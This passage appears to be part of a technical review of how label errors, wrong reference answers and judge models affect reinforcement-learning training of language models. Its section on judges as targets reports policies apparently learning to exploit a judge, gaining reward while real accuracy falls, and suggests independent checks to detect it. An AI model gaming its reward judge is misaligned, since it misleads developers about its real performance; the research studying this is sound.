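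| Errors shared by the group | Comparison preserved | Comparison reversed | All labels the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse everything, 10% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Separate draws, a = b = 10% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| Separate draws, a = 0.5%, b = 10% | 89.6% | 0.05% | 10.4% |

The last row resembles a rule-based checker. Its shared errors almost always remove the contrast between responses, which wastes the prompt but teaches the policy nothing false. A reward model trained on pairs would lose the same prompts. Swapping a and b doesn't change the formula's result, so experiments with this kind of error can't determine which rate matters more.

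All these artificial errors were random and changed each time the policy returned to a problem, so they poorly imitated the effect of a wrong reference answer, which causes the same error every time.

### Wrong references that the policy already believes

Zhu and Kang tested persistent errors by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose references were the model's own wrong answers, after removing those that turned out to be right. When every reference was wrong, the trained model's accuracy was lower than after training on correct references, by 9.0 percentage points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another set of competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded just for putting something in a box.

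These rewards averaged 149% higher than those from correct references, because the policy already tended to give the wrong answers. Its choice of words also became less varied, and its solutions grew shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME compared with 1,343 after training on correct references. With several attempts per problem, this policy solved up to 6.1 percentage points fewer problems than the untrained model. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the rewards strengthen existing mistakes and make the policy less likely to try anything else.

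The theory predicts this for the affected questions, where b is 100% and J therefore equals −a. J is negative whenever some of the policy's responses repeat the mistake, and it becomes more negative as the policy repeats it more often. Averaging J over the whole dataset hides these negative values.

The damage was smaller when only some references were wrong. With 10% wrong, the loss was about 1.5 points, similar to that from random errors. Zhu and Kang found no level at which wrong references were harmless.

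The same percentage of "noise" can leave very different amounts of information in the labels. If 50% of labels are flipped at random, J is zero and the labels contain no information. If 50% of references are wrong, the labels for the other questions are still right. If a fifth of the incorrect responses to the affected questions match the reference, and the two halves of the dataset are equally difficult, then overall b is 50%, a is 10% and J is 0.40. Reporting a and b separately for each group of questions would make studies of label noise easier to compare.

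Training with random references lowered the policy's accuracy to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Under the theory, the policy should barely change, because random references almost never match any response and J should therefore be close to zero. The rare accidental matches may have caused the drop, since a single match in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87. Zhu and Kang didn't test this explanation.

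Human errors in the references had a similar effect. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters learned to write database queries from the 600 BIRD examples, either in their original form or after Zhu and Kang corrected 62% of them. On a corrected test set, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the originals than after training on the corrected examples. This is strong evidence that fixing references is worthwhile when so many are wrong.

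### Correcting the rewards

If a and b are known, a developer can replace each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b).

The corrected reward averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, as it would with perfect labels. If 2% of incorrect responses are labelled correct and 5% of correct responses are labelled incorrect, a reward of 1 becomes 1.05 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.02.

In standard GRPO, however, this correction has no effect if the same two rates apply to every response. It subtracts one constant from all the rewards and divides them by another, and calculating the advantages removes both changes. The correction can matter in methods that don't rescale the rewards, or when the error rates differ between responses. For a reward model trained as a classifier, the same formula recovers estimates of η from the scores without changing their order.

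Zhu and Kang tried a more elaborate method, policy gradient with forward correction, and gave it the true error rates. They also tested four other changes to GRPO that might have helped with errors. With 50% wrong references, none of the five improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct references. On the database queries, models trained with forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected examples.

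These methods assume that errors are random with known rates, but a wrong reference answer affects how every response to that question is labelled. Correcting for this would require knowing which references are wrong, and a developer who knew that could remove them.

### When the judge becomes the target

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the program tests with a judge, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, the final average reward on correctly tested problems was 0.869, close to the 0.884 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652.

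Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. The smaller judge's rewards kept rising while the policy's real performance fell, so the policy may have been learning to exploit the judge. Plesner and colleagues caution that this isn't proof, because the judge's rewards and the real scores came from different problems. They also measured each judge on its own policy's programs, so part of the difference in precision could come from the policies.

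Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiments include a clearer case of exploitation. A trained judge looked accurate on ordinary responses before the policy's training, but began to reward wrong answers during it. A developer can watch for this by having people or a different checker mark a small sample of the policy's newest responses throughout training. If the judge's rewards rise and the independent marks don't, the policy is probably exploiting the judge.

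### Do rewards need an accurate judge?

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report that inexpensive judges can work almost as well as expensive ones. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, and the judge decided which ones a response met. The reward was the total weight of the criteria met, with deductions for undesirable ones. Three leading models then scored the trained policies.

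On average, policies trained with the open model Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored 0.01 below those trained with the best judge for each test, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Gemma cost about $0.45 per 1,000 medical questions, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three models that did the final scoring. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the training results, so it might do worse in a new setting. They also didn't train a policy with any of the three scoring models, so a more expensive judge might have been better.

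A judge's agreement with the scoring models only partly predicted how useful it was for training. Judges with very low agreement tended to produce weak policies. But on the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement, with F1 scores of 0.76. The policy trained on Gemma's verdicts was among the best, while the Qwen3 8B policy trained on Qwen3 8B's verdicts ended up worse than before training. A plausible explanation is that the judge shared the policy's mistakes, but the study doesn't establish this.

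Other results seem to favour more accurate judges. Adding a trained verifier to Math-Verify helped science training in Huang and colleagues' experiment. One of the two VerifyBench papers also linked more accurate judges to larger gains. Aggarwal and colleagues found that o3 was nearly always right when it disagreed with Math-Verify on complicated formulas.

This conflict is smaller than it looks. Aggarwal and colleagues' result supports using a language model rather than fixed rules, and the small Qwen3-4B did almost as well as o3 on the same answers. A judge can therefore be accurate enough for difficult formats without being expensive.

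The tasks also differ in how much one error matters. Suppose one response meets 8 of 12 equally important criteria, another meets 4, and a judge gets each verdict wrong 20% of the time at random. The better response gets the higher reward 84% of the time, the worse one does 7% of the time, and they tie 9% of the time. With a single correctness label and the same error rate, a correct response beats an incorrect one only 64% of the time, and they tie 32% of the time. Averaging over criteria reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't help if the judge's errors favour the same style on every criterion.

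The type of error explains much of the remaining difference:

| Study | Task | Errors | Loss compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Short programs | Random reversals of 20% of groups | Under 1 point |
| Plesner and colleagues | Short programs | Random errors in individual responses, 10% | 2 to 3 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | Short programs | A 4-billion-parameter judge | 23 points |
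| Zhu and Kang | Mathematics | The model's own mistakes as 10% of references | About 1.5 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Mathematics | The model's own mistakes as all references | 8.5 to 10 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Database queries | Human errors in 62% of examples | 5.7 to 12.1 points |

Points for the programming task are hundredths of the average reward, and the others are percentage points of accuracy, so they are only roughly comparable. Within the programming task, though, the policy and the measure were the same. Random errors at a 10% rate reduced the average reward by at most about 3 points, while the small judge reduced it by 23. The judge's error rates were also different, so the whole gap can't be attributed to its errors being systematic.

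The mathematics results also depend heavily on the amount of error. The large losses came when most or all of the references were wrong, and few developers would knowingly accept that much error.

None of these experiments changes only whether the errors follow a recognisable style while keeping the task, the policy and both error rates fixed. The programming task would suit such a test because running the programs gives reliable labels. One set of labels could then mark a random 10% of correct programs as wrong, and another could mark the same number of correct programs as wrong but choose only those that use recursion. Training a reward model and a policy on each set would show whether the policy avoids recursion while the reward model continues to give recursive programs lower scores.
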